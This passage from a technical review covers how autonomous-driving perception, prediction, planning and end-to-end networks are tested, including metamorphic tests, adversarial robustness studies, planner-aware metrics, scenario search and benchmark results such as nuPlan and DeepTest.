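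Other relations require the output to change in a known way. If the tester turns the camera view, the boxes must turn with it. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) lists relations that ChatGPT proposed for vehicle perception, including changes in brightness, image scale, background and the density of a point cloud. Many are useful starting points, but they are not yet tests. One states that a change in point density should not "fundamentally" alter which objects the network identifies. A tester must replace that word with a numerical limit. For example, if a distant pedestrian has four points and the tester removes two, Apollo's three-point minimum will remove the pedestrian from the output, as the programmers intended.

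In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) examine networks that detect objects, divide images into regions and recognise lanes. They describe such systems as highly sensitive to noise and changes in lighting. *TigAug* (2025) tests traffic-light detection using altered copies of existing pictures, a technique called image augmentation.

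Real conditions also occur together, such as fog at dusk with dirt on the lens. To reduce the number of combinations testers must run, Arif and Hartung (2026) developed TestifAI, a tool that uses a network's results with one or two changes to predict its results with three or four. Across five image and language classification tasks, its overall error in estimating robustness was below 7%, and it needed 60–80% fewer runs of the network. The saving may be smaller for the detectors used in driving, which must find many objects of different sizes instead of giving one label per input. The prediction for a single combination could also be badly wrong even when the overall error is below 7%.

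### Adding objects to images and point clouds

A tester can also add an object, such as a car, to a recorded scene. The network should then detect the car and everything it detected before, except what the car now hides. With a single camera, the tester may only need to paste in a picture, but with several sensors, the tester must make matching changes to the data from each.

MultiTest does this for camera and lidar in five steps:

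1. A neural network identifies the road points in the lidar recording. The tool builds a road surface from them and samples possible positions and headings for the new car.
2. The tool rejects any position where the car would collide with an existing object.
3. It traces virtual laser beams from a sensor with the real lidar's settings and records where each beam first hits the car. It then removes a few points at random and adds measurement noise.
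4. It renders the same car through a virtual copy of the real camera and adjusts the colours to match the scene.
5. It removes the lidar points and pixels that the new car would hide.

The tool keeps the new scene if the network makes more serious errors than before, and otherwise tries again. It makes up to five attempts for each car and inserts up to three cars.

Gao and colleagues applied this to 200 KITTI scenes, using 1,674 car models and repeating each experiment five times. They tested a camera network, a lidar network and three networks that fuse data from both sensors. CLOCs merges the final detections from each sensor, EPNet combines features inside the network, and FConv uses boxes from the image to select part of the point cloud.

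The guided tests lowered AP for three-dimensional detection by an average of 22.8 points out of 100, compared with about 9 points when the tool inserted cars at random, without searching for difficult positions. For two-dimensional detection, AP fell by 18.5 points with guided tests and 11.5 with random insertion. In three-dimensional detection, the guided tests also exposed an average of 108 missed objects per network, compared with 72 for random insertion.

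EPNet and FConv scored similarly for three-dimensional detection on the ordinary KITTI test, at 89.5 and 90.4. Guided insertion of extra cars in awkward places lowered EPNet's score by 10.3 points and FConv's by 32.3, so the ordinary test did not reveal that FConv was much more vulnerable to such changes. The experiment included only one network for each kind of fusion, so it cannot show whether the fusion method caused the difference.

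Gao and colleagues also combined two older tools, one for images and one for point clouds. To measure whether the sensors agreed, they projected the inserted car's lidar box onto the image and calculated its IoU with the image box. The average IoU was 0.01 for the combined tools and 0.82 for MultiTest. The combined tools gave the network one car in the image and a different car in the point cloud, which might be useful for testing a misaligned sensor but is not an ordinary traffic scene.

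MultiTest may count some errors that the network could not reasonably be expected to avoid. It excuses a missed object only when the inserted car hides more than 90% of it, so failing to detect a car that is 85% hidden still counts as an error. The study inserted only cars, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians, and it used single frames, so it did not test tracking. MultiTest also does not simulate radar, which would require realistically modeling reflections from surfaces such as guardrails.

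The retraining experiment has a similar weakness. After the researchers added a fifth of the generated scenes to the training data, average AP on the remaining generated scenes rose from 69.1 to 86.2. The networks may have learned to handle crowded roads better, but they may also have learned to recognise the slightly artificial appearance of inserted cars. A test on new recordings of real crowded roads would distinguish between these explanations.

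In a more recent experiment, described in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) inserted virtual obstacles into the camera and depth-sensor data of a small model car while it was moving. Cameras around the indoor track measured the car's position 100 times a second so that a simulator could draw the obstacles from the car's viewpoint. Software blended them into the real camera image and, for the depth data, used the nearer of the real and virtual surfaces at each point. The team ran hundreds of matched tests in simulation, with this mixed data, and with real obstacles.

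Mixing virtual obstacles into real sensor data came closer to real perception than full simulation did. Differences in the sensor data also affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how the car responded to commands. This supports changing as little of a recording as possible. However, the depth sensor reached only five metres and the rooms had no rain or low sun, so the result is only suggestive for road vehicles.

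### How often are generated inputs invalid?

A failure on a generated picture matters only if the picture still makes sense. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels the network is supposed to use. This is a weaker condition than realism, since a strangely coloured dog can still be recognisable as a dog.

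Riccio and Tonella examined five generators on three image classification tasks. Some generators changed pixels directly, and some of these were also designed to raise neuron coverage. Others used generative networks or altered a simplified description of the image, such as the curves that form a handwritten digit. Riccio and Tonella then had 220 people and two automated validators judge the generated images.

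The validators compress each picture and reconstruct it with a network trained on normal examples. A poor reconstruction suggests that the picture is unlike the training data. Some monitors for unfamiliar inputs use the same principle. The validators accepted 84% of the generated pictures, and their judgments matched people's 78% of the time. However, some valid pictures no longer matched their labels. If a generator turns a 3 into a clear 8 but keeps the label 3, the test reports an error when the network correctly answers 8.

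These percentages do not transfer directly to driving, because the study tested classification rather than detection in street scenes. The validators performed worse on complex pictures than on simple ones, so automatic filtering may work less well on images of busy streets. Testers should have people inspect at least a sample of the failures a generator reports.

*AutoMT* (2025) uses several language-model agents to create metamorphic tests for driving systems. The researchers asked people to rate the realism of 118 generated cases. The mean rating was 3.61 and the median was 4, with 64.5% of the cases rated above neutral. Agreement between the raters was only fair (a weighted kappa of 0.27, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

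Participants described some of the low-rated cases as blurry or unnaturally smooth. The researchers attributed this to the video generator, which predicted the motion of newly added objects poorly. If a driving system fails on such a video, the tester cannot tell whether the traffic situation or the strange motion caused the failure.

Realism ratings also depend on the comparison. Sixteen people preferred MultiTest's scenes to those from three simpler versions of the same process. The participants ranked only generated scenes, so the result shows that MultiTest improved on the alternatives, but not that people would mistake its scenes for recordings.

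### What an adversarial attack shows

In a digital attack on a picture *x*, the tester looks for a change δ that makes the output for *x* + δ wrong without changing any pixel value by more than a small amount ε. If the tester can read the network's parameters, they can use calculus to work out how to adjust each pixel to increase the error. In a black-box attack, the tester can't read the parameters and has to try many pictures and watch how the outputs change. In both cases, the oracle is the assumption that such a small change does not alter the correct answer.

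A successful attack proves that the network can fail very close to a picture it handles correctly, but shows little about how often this happens in ordinary driving. A simplified network shows why. It multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds the results. If the weights all have size *w*, an attacker who changes every value by ε and chooses the direction of each change can shift the total by *n*ε*w*. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about √*n* × ε*w*. For a picture with three million values, the attack therefore shifts the total about 1,700 times as far. Real networks are more complicated, but the same effect helps explain why a network can handle a picture correctly despite random camera noise and still fail on an adversarial version of it.

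Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level methods more relevant to security than to functional testing, since comparable corruption is unlikely unless the camera malfunctions. Because these methods only search close to existing pictures, they can miss a serious fault that appears on very different inputs, such as a network's failure to recognise people in wheelchairs. If an attack finds no errors, the network may be robust, or the search may have been too weak.

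Physical attacks place a pattern or object in the world. The tester designs it on a computer, prints or builds it, and records it from different distances and angles and in different light. A physical attack is harder than a digital one because the same pattern must work in many pictures. A successful pattern can make the network fail for several seconds, which tracking cannot easily correct.

Using more than one sensor makes an attack harder but not impossible. Gao and colleagues cite *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao and colleagues' 2021 study of physical attacks on perception systems that combine camera and LiDAR data.

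A successful physical attack is direct evidence of a security weakness, but its relevance to everyday safety depends on whether similar patterns occur without an attacker. Practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues gave clothing colours as one such case. If an attack with a printed T-shirt succeeds, a useful next step is therefore to record people in many ordinary printed shirts and compare recall with that for plain shirts, which would test whether the weakness extends to real road users.

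### Giving dangerous errors more weight

All the scores so far treat a missed pedestrian in front of the car and one far away on the pavement as the same error. The simplest correction is to give nearby errors more weight. When MultiTest searches for difficult scenes, it multiplies each missed object by

1 − min(*d*, *d*ₘₐₓ) / *d*ₘₐₓ

where *d* is the object's distance and *d*ₘₐₓ the greatest distance at which the lidar can recognise objects. If that limit is 100 metres, a miss at 10 metres has a weight of 0.9 and a miss at 90 metres a weight of 0.1. For false detections, the tool also multiplies by the network's confidence. It then combines the scores, giving missed objects half of the total weight and false detections and location errors a quarter each.

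Distance is easy to calculate but can be misleading. A parked car 10 metres to the side gets the same weight as a child 10 metres ahead. The danger also depends on speed. A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour needs about 113 metres to stop if it starts braking after one second and slows by 7 metres per second squared. At that speed, missing an obstacle 90 metres away is extremely dangerous, even though its weight is only 0.1. Testers can assign higher weights to the area directly ahead, but fixed weights still don't account for what the car is about to do.

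A different approach is to measure how much a perception error changes the planned path. The planning Kullback–Leibler divergence (PKL) uses a planner trained to imitate human driving. The tester runs it once with the reference objects and once with the objects that the network detected. Each run gives probabilities for where the car will go over the next few moments. The score compares the two sets of probabilities, *p* from the reference and *q* from the network:

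PKL = Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

If the network misses a distant parked car that would not have affected the planner's driving, the PKL score is close to zero. Missing a pedestrian on the planned path gives a high score. Researchers found that ranking the entries in a public detection challenge by PKL would have changed the order considerably. PKL also matched people's judgement of which errors were dangerous better than the challenge's own score did.

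PKL's weakness is that it measures a change in one planner's behaviour. If that planner ignores pedestrians at the roadside, PKL would not penalise a perception system for missing them. PKL can also be high when the change in path is safe, as with an unnecessary but gentle lane change.

Testers can instead define danger with a formal model of safe driving, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The model gives a set of safe actions for any arrangement of road users. The tester calculates this set twice, once from the network's output and once from the reference. A perception error is potentially dangerous if the network's set contains an action that the reference set does not.

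For example, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 28 metres to stop, using the same delay and braking as before. If a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead but the network places her at 36 metres, the car appears to have 8 metres left before it must brake, when it has only 2. If the error persists, the car will stop 6 metres past her position. The same 6-metre error at a distance of 90 metres leaves time for correction. An ordinary IoU test would count both errors as a missed pedestrian plus a false detection, because the predicted and labelled three-dimensional boxes do not overlap in either case, whereas comparing safe actions distinguishes the two.

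Misclassification can also change the danger. If a planner leaves less room for cyclists than for pedestrians, mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist increases the potential harm. A metric called incurred severity compares the worst possible harm from the planner's chosen action with the worst possible harm from the action it would have chosen with correct information. To use this metric, the tester must know how the planner responds to each type of road user and recalculate the results when that response changes. The formal model does not depend on one planner's details, but its results apply to the vehicle only if the planner follows the model.

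## How are learned prediction and planning tested?

Prediction and planning both produce paths. Testers can check a predicted path for a pedestrian against the path the pedestrian actually takes over the next few seconds. They need other ways to judge a planned path because there is no single correct answer to compare it with.

### Distance from the real path

Testers usually run prediction networks on recorded traffic. The input covers the past two or three seconds, and the prediction the next few. If ŷₜ is the predicted position at moment *t*, yₜ the real one, and *T* the number of moments, the average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last moment:

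ADE = (1/*T*) × Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖

Suppose a network predicts a pedestrian's position one, two, three and four seconds ahead, with errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4 metres. The average displacement error (ADE) is 0.7 metres, and the final displacement error (FDE) is 1.4 metres. A third measure, the miss rate, is the share of predictions whose final position is off by more than a set distance. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a threshold of 2 metres.

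Many networks predict several paths, since a cyclist approaching a junction may turn or ride straight on. The usual scores for these networks, which *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* (2022) calls minADE and minFDE, count only the predicted path closest to what happened. If a network predicts five paths straight on and one to the left, and the cyclist turns left, minADE can be almost zero even if the network gave the left turn a probability of 2%. A planner, however, has to act before anyone knows which path is right. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) warns that the minimum rewards "lucky" samples, and averages the error over 20 predictions instead. But an average penalises a network for including a second path that was a real possibility.

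### What a low average hides

Ranking networks by average displacement error (ADE) can put one first even when it alone makes a mistake that could kill someone. In a hypothetical test with 100 pedestrians, 99 stay on the pavement and one steps into the road. Network A is off by 0.3 metres for each of the 99, but it predicts that the last pedestrian will wait at the kerb and is off by 3 metres. Network B predicts the step into the road and is off by 0.4 metres for every pedestrian. Network A ranks first because its ADE is 0.33 metres, compared with 0.4 metres for B.

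The direction of an error also matters, but a measure of distance alone counts one metre along the pavement the same as one metre towards the road. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore measured errors to the left, right, front and rear separately. For vehicles, they treat an average error of 1.85 metres, half a lane's width in their data, as probably large enough to change what the automated car does.

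### Changing the observed tracks

To find such errors, testers slightly alter the path a road user took before the moment of prediction and check whether the predicted path changes far more than the original path did. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) identified 17 papers on the subject and found that altering past paths was the most common approach, mostly with ADE and FDE as the measures.

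Zhang and colleagues took 100 scenes from each of three datasets and used an optimiser to move one vehicle's past positions by up to a metre, in whatever way most increased the prediction error. They kept the vehicle's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's mean, so that a real car could drive the altered path. Across ten combinations of network and dataset, average displacement error (ADE) rose by 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by 150% on average, and 62% of the attacks caused an average error of more than half a lane's width. With changes limited to 20 centimetres, ADE on one urban dataset still rose by 86%. Perception systems can easily misplace a car by that much, although random errors rarely form the worst possible pattern.

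In one case, a car was driving straight ahead in the lane next to the automated car. Zhang and colleagues altered its path by at most half a metre over three seconds, and the average leftward error in its predicted path grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The predicted path then crossed that of the automated car, as if the other car were changing lanes. Under Apollo's planning logic, the automated car would brake at 12 metres per second squared, beyond the normal limit in Apollo's configuration, and risk being hit from behind.

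The most accurate network in ordinary traffic was not always the most robust. On a highway dataset, Trajectron++ had an average displacement error of 2.31 metres before the attack and 9.64 metres after it. The error of a simpler network, FQA, rose from 5.44 to 7.05 metres. FQA relies mainly on the last two observed positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect on it. Training on randomly altered tracks and smoothing the inputs reduced the error under attack by 26% on average, but increased the error in ordinary traffic by 11%.

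Altering only the past can make the reference wrong. Suppose a driver is about to turn left, and the tester changes her approach so that the network predicts she will go straight on. If the new approach is too fast or too far over for a left turn, she really would have to go straight on, and the network is right. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, avoid this by altering the path both before and after the moment of prediction. They change the vehicle's acceleration *a* and the curvature of its path κ, and calculate the speed *v* and heading θ for each time step Δ*t*:

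*v*(*t*+1) = *v*(*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*

θ(*t*+1) = θ(*t*) + *v*(*t*)κ(*t*)Δ*t*

The positions follow from these values, so a vehicle could still drive the whole path. The method can also search directly for the worst kind of mistake, in which the other vehicle hits the automated car while the network predicts that it will pass safely. Schumann and colleagues found such cases in a leading network. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier attack, also used a vehicle model, and its altered tracks led a simulated automated car off the road or into other vehicles.

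Other tests change the scene instead of searching for the worst path. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) removes road users who don't influence the person whose path the network predicts. The prediction should then stay nearly the same, which makes this a metamorphic relation. The paper also adds random noise to the tracks to imitate sensor and perception errors. *STEP* (2025), a benchmark platform, uses recordings from Germany to test networks trained mostly on American traffic, and compares them with networks trained on the German data. *ControlledShifts* (2026) makes targeted changes to the conditions in urban scenes.

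None of these tests covers every possible change. *TrajRS* (2026) defines a stricter requirement for pedestrian prediction, which is that the displacement error must stay below a limit *s* for every change within a radius *r* of the original tracks. It distinguishes networks that meet the limit with every path they output from those that meet it only with their best path. A planner that considers all the paths needs the first kind of network.

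### Prediction error and driving

A prediction matters because it affects how the car drives. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested ten predictors, from a constant-speed formula to large networks, with two planners in simulated dense traffic. They scored the driving on how often another road user came within one metre, average speed and smoothness. How well the car drove correlated strongly with the predictor's error during the simulated drive, but not with its error on a fixed dataset.

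The difference arises because a predictor's output affects the traffic it has to predict next. If it wrongly expects a car to cut in, the automated vehicle brakes, the surrounding traffic reacts, and the predictor then faces a situation that is not in any recording. Planner-based measures such as PKL, which weigh an error by its effect on the planned path, also do not capture this feedback when testers calculate them on recordings.

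Tran and colleagues also found that the balance between a network's accuracy and speed determined the result in real-time driving, because an accurate but slow network delivers its prediction late. However, their simulated road users follow a motion model, so the correlation might be weaker among human drivers.

### Judging a plan without a correct answer

A planner that meets a stationary vehicle may reasonably wait or go round it, so testers look for outcomes that no acceptable plan should have. The simplest is a collision. A car can avoid most collisions by never moving, so a test must also require progress, such as reaching the destination within a time limit.

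Traffic rules provide further oracles if testers can state them precisely. Suppose a rule requires a car to drive at no more than 5 metres per second whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres. With *d* as the distance to the pedestrian and *v* as the car's speed, the rule in temporal logic is:

φ = always (*d*(*t*) > 10 or *v*(*t*) ≤ 5)

A simulated run either satisfies this formula or violates it. A robustness value ρ adds how close the run came to the boundary:

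ρ = minₜ max(*d*(*t*) − 10, 5 − *v*(*t*))

The maximum corresponds to the "or" in the rule, because satisfying either half is enough, and the minimum corresponds to the "always", because the worst moment determines the result. If the worst moment comes when the car passes a pedestrian at a distance of 8 metres and a speed of 4.5 metres per second, ρ is max(−2, 0.5) = 0.5, and the car has obeyed the rule by a small margin. At the same distance and 6 metres per second, ρ is max(−2, −1) = −1, which is a violation. Both runs would pass a collision check. Because the formula compares metres with metres per second, testers have to choose a scale for each quantity, and that choice affects which run looks worse.

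Testers also have to interpret collisions, because some are not the planner's fault. But proving that a car never causes an accident is not enough. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* that a system meant to be safer than human drivers must also avoid preventable accidents that others cause.

Whether a collision was avoidable depends on the tester's assumptions. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. With a delay of one second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 28 metres to stop, so it cannot avoid her by braking. If the delay is only 0.3 seconds, it needs about 18 metres, and the collision counts as a planner failure. The collision also counts as a failure if the tester expects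 the car to slow down before it reaches the van, because at 30 kilometres an hour it could stop in time even with the one-second delay. Testers should therefore state the delay, the deceleration and the moment from which they hold the planner responsible.

### Searching for scenarios that cause failures

Random scenarios are mostly harmless, so testers use an optimiser to look for dangerous ones. A search has five steps:

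1. The tester chooses the scenario parameters and their ranges. Zhong and colleagues distinguish a functional scenario, described in words, from a logical one, which gives ranges such as a speed of 10 to 20 metres per second, and a concrete one, which fixes a value such as 15. The search explores the ranges of a logical scenario.
2. The tester defines an objective, a number that measures how close a run came to failure. This could be the smallest distance between two vehicles.
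3. The optimiser proposes concrete scenarios. A genetic algorithm keeps the most dangerous ones found so far and makes altered copies. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to earlier results and tries the most promising values, which suits slow simulations.
4. The simulator runs each scenario, the oracle checks for failures, and the optimiser uses the scores to choose the next scenarios.
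5. The tester groups failures that have the same cause. Otherwise, a hundred versions of one cut-in look like a hundred faults.

Falsification is the same search with ρ as the objective, and it succeeds when ρ becomes negative. Zhong and colleagues list Sim-ATAV, a tool that searches for the first violation of a requirement. It uses simulated annealing, an optimiser that sometimes accepts a less dangerous scenario to avoid getting stuck. If ρ is still positive when the search ends, the optimiser may have missed a violation.

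### SafePlanner

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) use a search tool of the same name to test the planner of Apollo 7.0 in a simulator. The planner consists of hand-written decision logic and path-optimisation algorithms, not a trained network. At every moment it selects one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights. Each scene has stages, such as stopping and creeping forward, and each stage runs tasks that compute the path.

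The researchers read the code to find every permitted change from one scene to another. They found 80 and could test 30, because the simulator's map lacked some features and other changes required a different configuration. They then added one other vehicle, driving in the same direction as the automated car. This vehicle could start in eight positions and perform nine manoeuvres, and the researchers kept the 32 combinations that might interfere with the automated car. Combining these with the scene changes gave 712 starting scenarios.

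A genetic algorithm then varied the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. Its objective was a weighted sum of the average distance between the vehicles, the car's average distance from the lane centre and its average angle to the lane. Brief danger may barely change these averages. If two cars are 30 metres apart for 19 seconds and half a metre apart for one, the average is still 28.5 metres. The tool counted a run as hazardous if the car collided, stood still for too long, or failed its task, such as reaching the destination or making an emergency stop.

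SafePlanner found 520 hazardous runs among 20,635 test runs, or 2.5%. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 156 groups using Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's data, then traced them by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. At most 113 of the 520 runs involved collisions. In the others, the car got stuck or did not complete its task, which can still be dangerous at a junction or in an emergency.

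Several failures had very specific causes. In one, the car could not reach its destination because the planner never produced a lane change. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the lane centres is less than half the combined width of the two lanes plus 0.3 metres. For lanes 3.5 metres wide, the limit is 3.8 metres, and the measured distance was 3.88 metres. In another case, the car replanned its route just after crossing a stop line. The code then no longer recognised the stop-sign scene, which was the only one that could remove the virtual wall holding the car in place, so the car stayed there permanently. The team corrected four causes, after which the failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

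Some failures were only partly due to the planner. In one collision with a stopped vehicle, the perception system did not reliably detect the vehicle until the car was about 20 metres away. The car could still have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but the path optimiser prioritised comfort and did not brake fully.

The tests reached 83.6% of the functions and 63.2% of the decision outcomes in the code the team measured. The team left out code it considered unreachable, code that needed another configuration, and code for scenarios outside the study, so coverage of the whole planner was lower.

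The evidence that SafePlanner is better than other tools is weak, because Kim and colleagues compared it only with reduced versions of itself. In nine-hour runs, random testing found 4 distinct faults, 40% of SafePlanner's total. Removing either the systematic scenarios or the genetic algorithm reduced that total by 30%, which implies a drop from about 10 faults to 7, a small difference for methods that depend on chance. The version without the genetic algorithm was still finding new faults after the full version had stopped, so a longer experiment might have narrowed the gap. The 15 causes are stronger evidence, because the team could explain them in the code and correct some of them.

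### Scoring a planner against human driving

Testers can also run a planner on a fixed set of ordinary scenarios instead of searching for failures. The nuPlan benchmark, built from 1,300 hours of real driving, allows a direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests. *NuPlan* (2021) describes an open-loop test that scores a planner on how closely it resembles the human driver, and two closed-loop tests. In one closed-loop test, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, and in the other they react to it.

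*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests several planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score measures errors in position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores combine progress, comfort, speed-limit compliance and time to collision. An at-fault collision usually reduces the scenario's closed-loop score to zero. All scores run from 0 to 100.

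| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM | rule-based | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | rule-based with learned corrections | 84 | 93 | 92 |
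| Recorded human path | – | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The rankings are almost reversed. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000, had the lowest open-loop score but drove better than every purely learned planner. It sets the car's acceleration from its speed *v* and the gap *s* to the vehicle ahead:

d*v*/d*t* = *a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v*₀ the desired speed, *s*\* the safe gap, and δ a constant that engineers choose. On an empty road, the car accelerates towards *v*₀. When the gap shrinks to *s*\*, the last term reaches 1 and the car stops accelerating. IDM scores badly in open loop partly because it may choose a different lane from the human driver, which counts as a large position error even though the choice is not a mistake.

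PDM-Open, the open-loop winner, receives only the centre line of its route and the car's own recent movement, with no information about other road users. This is enough to imitate a human path closely, but in closed loop its small errors accumulate and the car can leave the road. PDM-Hybrid is even clearer evidence against open-loop scores. It uses a network to correct PDM-Closed's path, but only the part more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller never uses. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

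These results are too old to rank today's planners, but they show that how closely a planner's path matches a human driver's is a poor measure of how safely it drives. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), from the nuPlan project, found the same reversal. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop scores for networks that drive from sensor data.

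The closed-loop scores also have faults. nuPlan's reactive vehicles follow IDM, so *Towards learning-based planning* warns that the traffic may favour an IDM planner. Vehicles that repeat recorded movements can drive into a car that has slowed down. The planners also receive perfect perception data. The recorded human path scored only 80 in reactive traffic, partly because the simulator's controller did not follow it exactly, so PDM-Closed's 92 does not mean that it drives better than people. PDM-Closed also does not change lanes. Dauner and colleagues, who used only one simulator, acknowledge most of these limits.

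### Which methods carry over to learned planners

Most methods for testing rule-based planners need only the planned path or the car's movement, so they also work on learned planners. These methods include collision checks, temporal-logic rules, avoidability checks, scenario search, falsification and closed-loop benchmarks. Testers can also use the altered tracks used on prediction networks, because a learned planner may react as strongly as those networks do to a slight change in a nearby road user's course.

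The parts of SafePlanner that rely on readable code do not work on a neural network. A network has no list of scenes from which to derive scenarios, and decision coverage reveals little about its learned behaviour. The network also gives no internal message such as "stopped for obstacle", so testers have to group failures by what happened on the road, which may put failures with different causes together. Faults are also harder to correct. An engineer can change Apollo's 0.3-metre buffer and rerun the affected scenarios, but retraining a network can change its behaviour anywhere, so testers have to rerun every test.

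Results from simulated traffic are less trustworthy when the planner is learned. nuPlan's reactive vehicles keep strictly to the lane centre and drive more passively than people. A network trained on human traffic might fail because these movements differ from its training data, while a formula that uses only the gap and the speed is less likely to be affected. Testers can check whether the simulated traffic caused a failure by rerunning the scenario with a different traffic model.

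Many planners combine learned and rule-based parts. All the leading entries in the 2023 nuPlan competition used a learned forecast followed by rule-based corrections. Testers can still use code coverage and fault tracing on the rules, and they can run the network with and without the rules to see how many of its dangerous plans the rules stop.

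## How are end-to-end driving networks tested?

A tester can give a separate planner a perfect list of road users, so that any bad path must be the planner's fault, but an end-to-end network takes in camera images or other sensor data and has no input for such a list. If the car hits a cyclist, the network may have failed to recognise her, predicted that she would stop, or chosen a bad path around her. There may be no message between perception and planning to show which of these happened.

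### What different outputs allow a tester to check

How much a tester can find out depends on what the network outputs besides its driving decision. The simplest networks output only a steering angle. Most recent ones output a trajectory, which a separate controller turns into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some also output the objects they detect, and a few also output text.

| Output | Example | What a tester can check |
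|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | Chauffeur | Difference from a human driver's angle, or from the network's own angle for a related image |
| Trajectory | TransFuser | Also whether the path leaves the road, meets another road user or makes progress |
| Trajectory and detected objects or signals | UniAD, InterFuser | Also missed objects, wrong traffic-light states, and whether the path fits what the network detected |
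| Trajectory and text | SimLingo | Also whether the text fits the scene and the path |

Intermediate outputs can help locate a fault. If InterFuser outputs "green" for a red light and the car drives on, the error probably arose in perception. If it outputs "red" and the car still drives on, the fault probably lies in the part that computes the path or in the hand-written safety controller that limits InterFuser's final commands.

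But a correct intermediate output does not prove that the planned path depends on it. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) noted that UniAD handles perception and prediction well, but its planner makes little use of the results. They suggest that this may explain its poor driving. A test of UniAD's detections could therefore show that it detects a pedestrian even if the pedestrian barely affects the path.

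To test whether a pedestrian affects the path an end-to-end network outputs, a tester can remove the pedestrian from the input image and see whether the path changes. A tester with access to the network's internal activations could instead alter the ones that represent the pedestrian, without changing the image.

### Steering angles in artificial rain and snow

The first widely known tests of end-to-end networks used altered photographs. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) examined three networks that had come second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the education company Udacity. Each network took images from a forward-facing camera and output a steering angle of up to 25 degrees to either side, scaled to between −1 and 1.

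Their tool changed the images in nine ways, including brightness, contrast, rotation, blur, fog and rain. It combined changes at random and kept the combinations that activated more of the network's units. It used this measure, called neuron coverage, as a guide to different driving behaviour, but the evidence for doing so was mixed. Coverage had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the steering angle in one network and about −0.1 in the other two.

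Fog should not change where the road goes, so the tool used a metamorphic relation as its oracle. However, a car can usually follow a road safely at slightly different steering angles. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed a deviation based on the network's ordinary error:

(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ̂ is the human label for the original image, θₜ is the network's output for the altered one, MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images, and λ is a tolerance the tester chooses. For the same λ, a less accurate network is allowed a larger difference between output and label. With an MSE of 0.06 and a λ of 5, the output may differ from the label by up to 0.55, or about 14 degrees.

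The tool reported 6,339 errors with the tolerance, λ, set to 5. Nearly two thirds of these (4,112) came from a single network, Rambo, in artificial fog. The total depends heavily on λ. For rain, the tool reported 6,133 errors with λ at 1, 741 with λ at 5 and 63 with λ at 10. Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, but they based this on still images without considering where the car would have gone.

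They also retrained one network on some of the foggy and rainy images. Its mean squared error on the remaining images fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The training and test images came from the same image-editing filters, so this does not show that the network would steer better in real rain.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that these filters produced unrealistic weather. For example, the filters drew rain as lines over the picture, but real rain also wets the camera and blurs the image. The team trained a generative network on sunny driving images and on 1,000 video frames each of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to convert the sunny images into snowy and rainy ones. They judged the results realistic by eye. Their oracle compared the driving network's steering angles for the converted and original images, and counted a difference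 above a fixed limit as an inconsistency.

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

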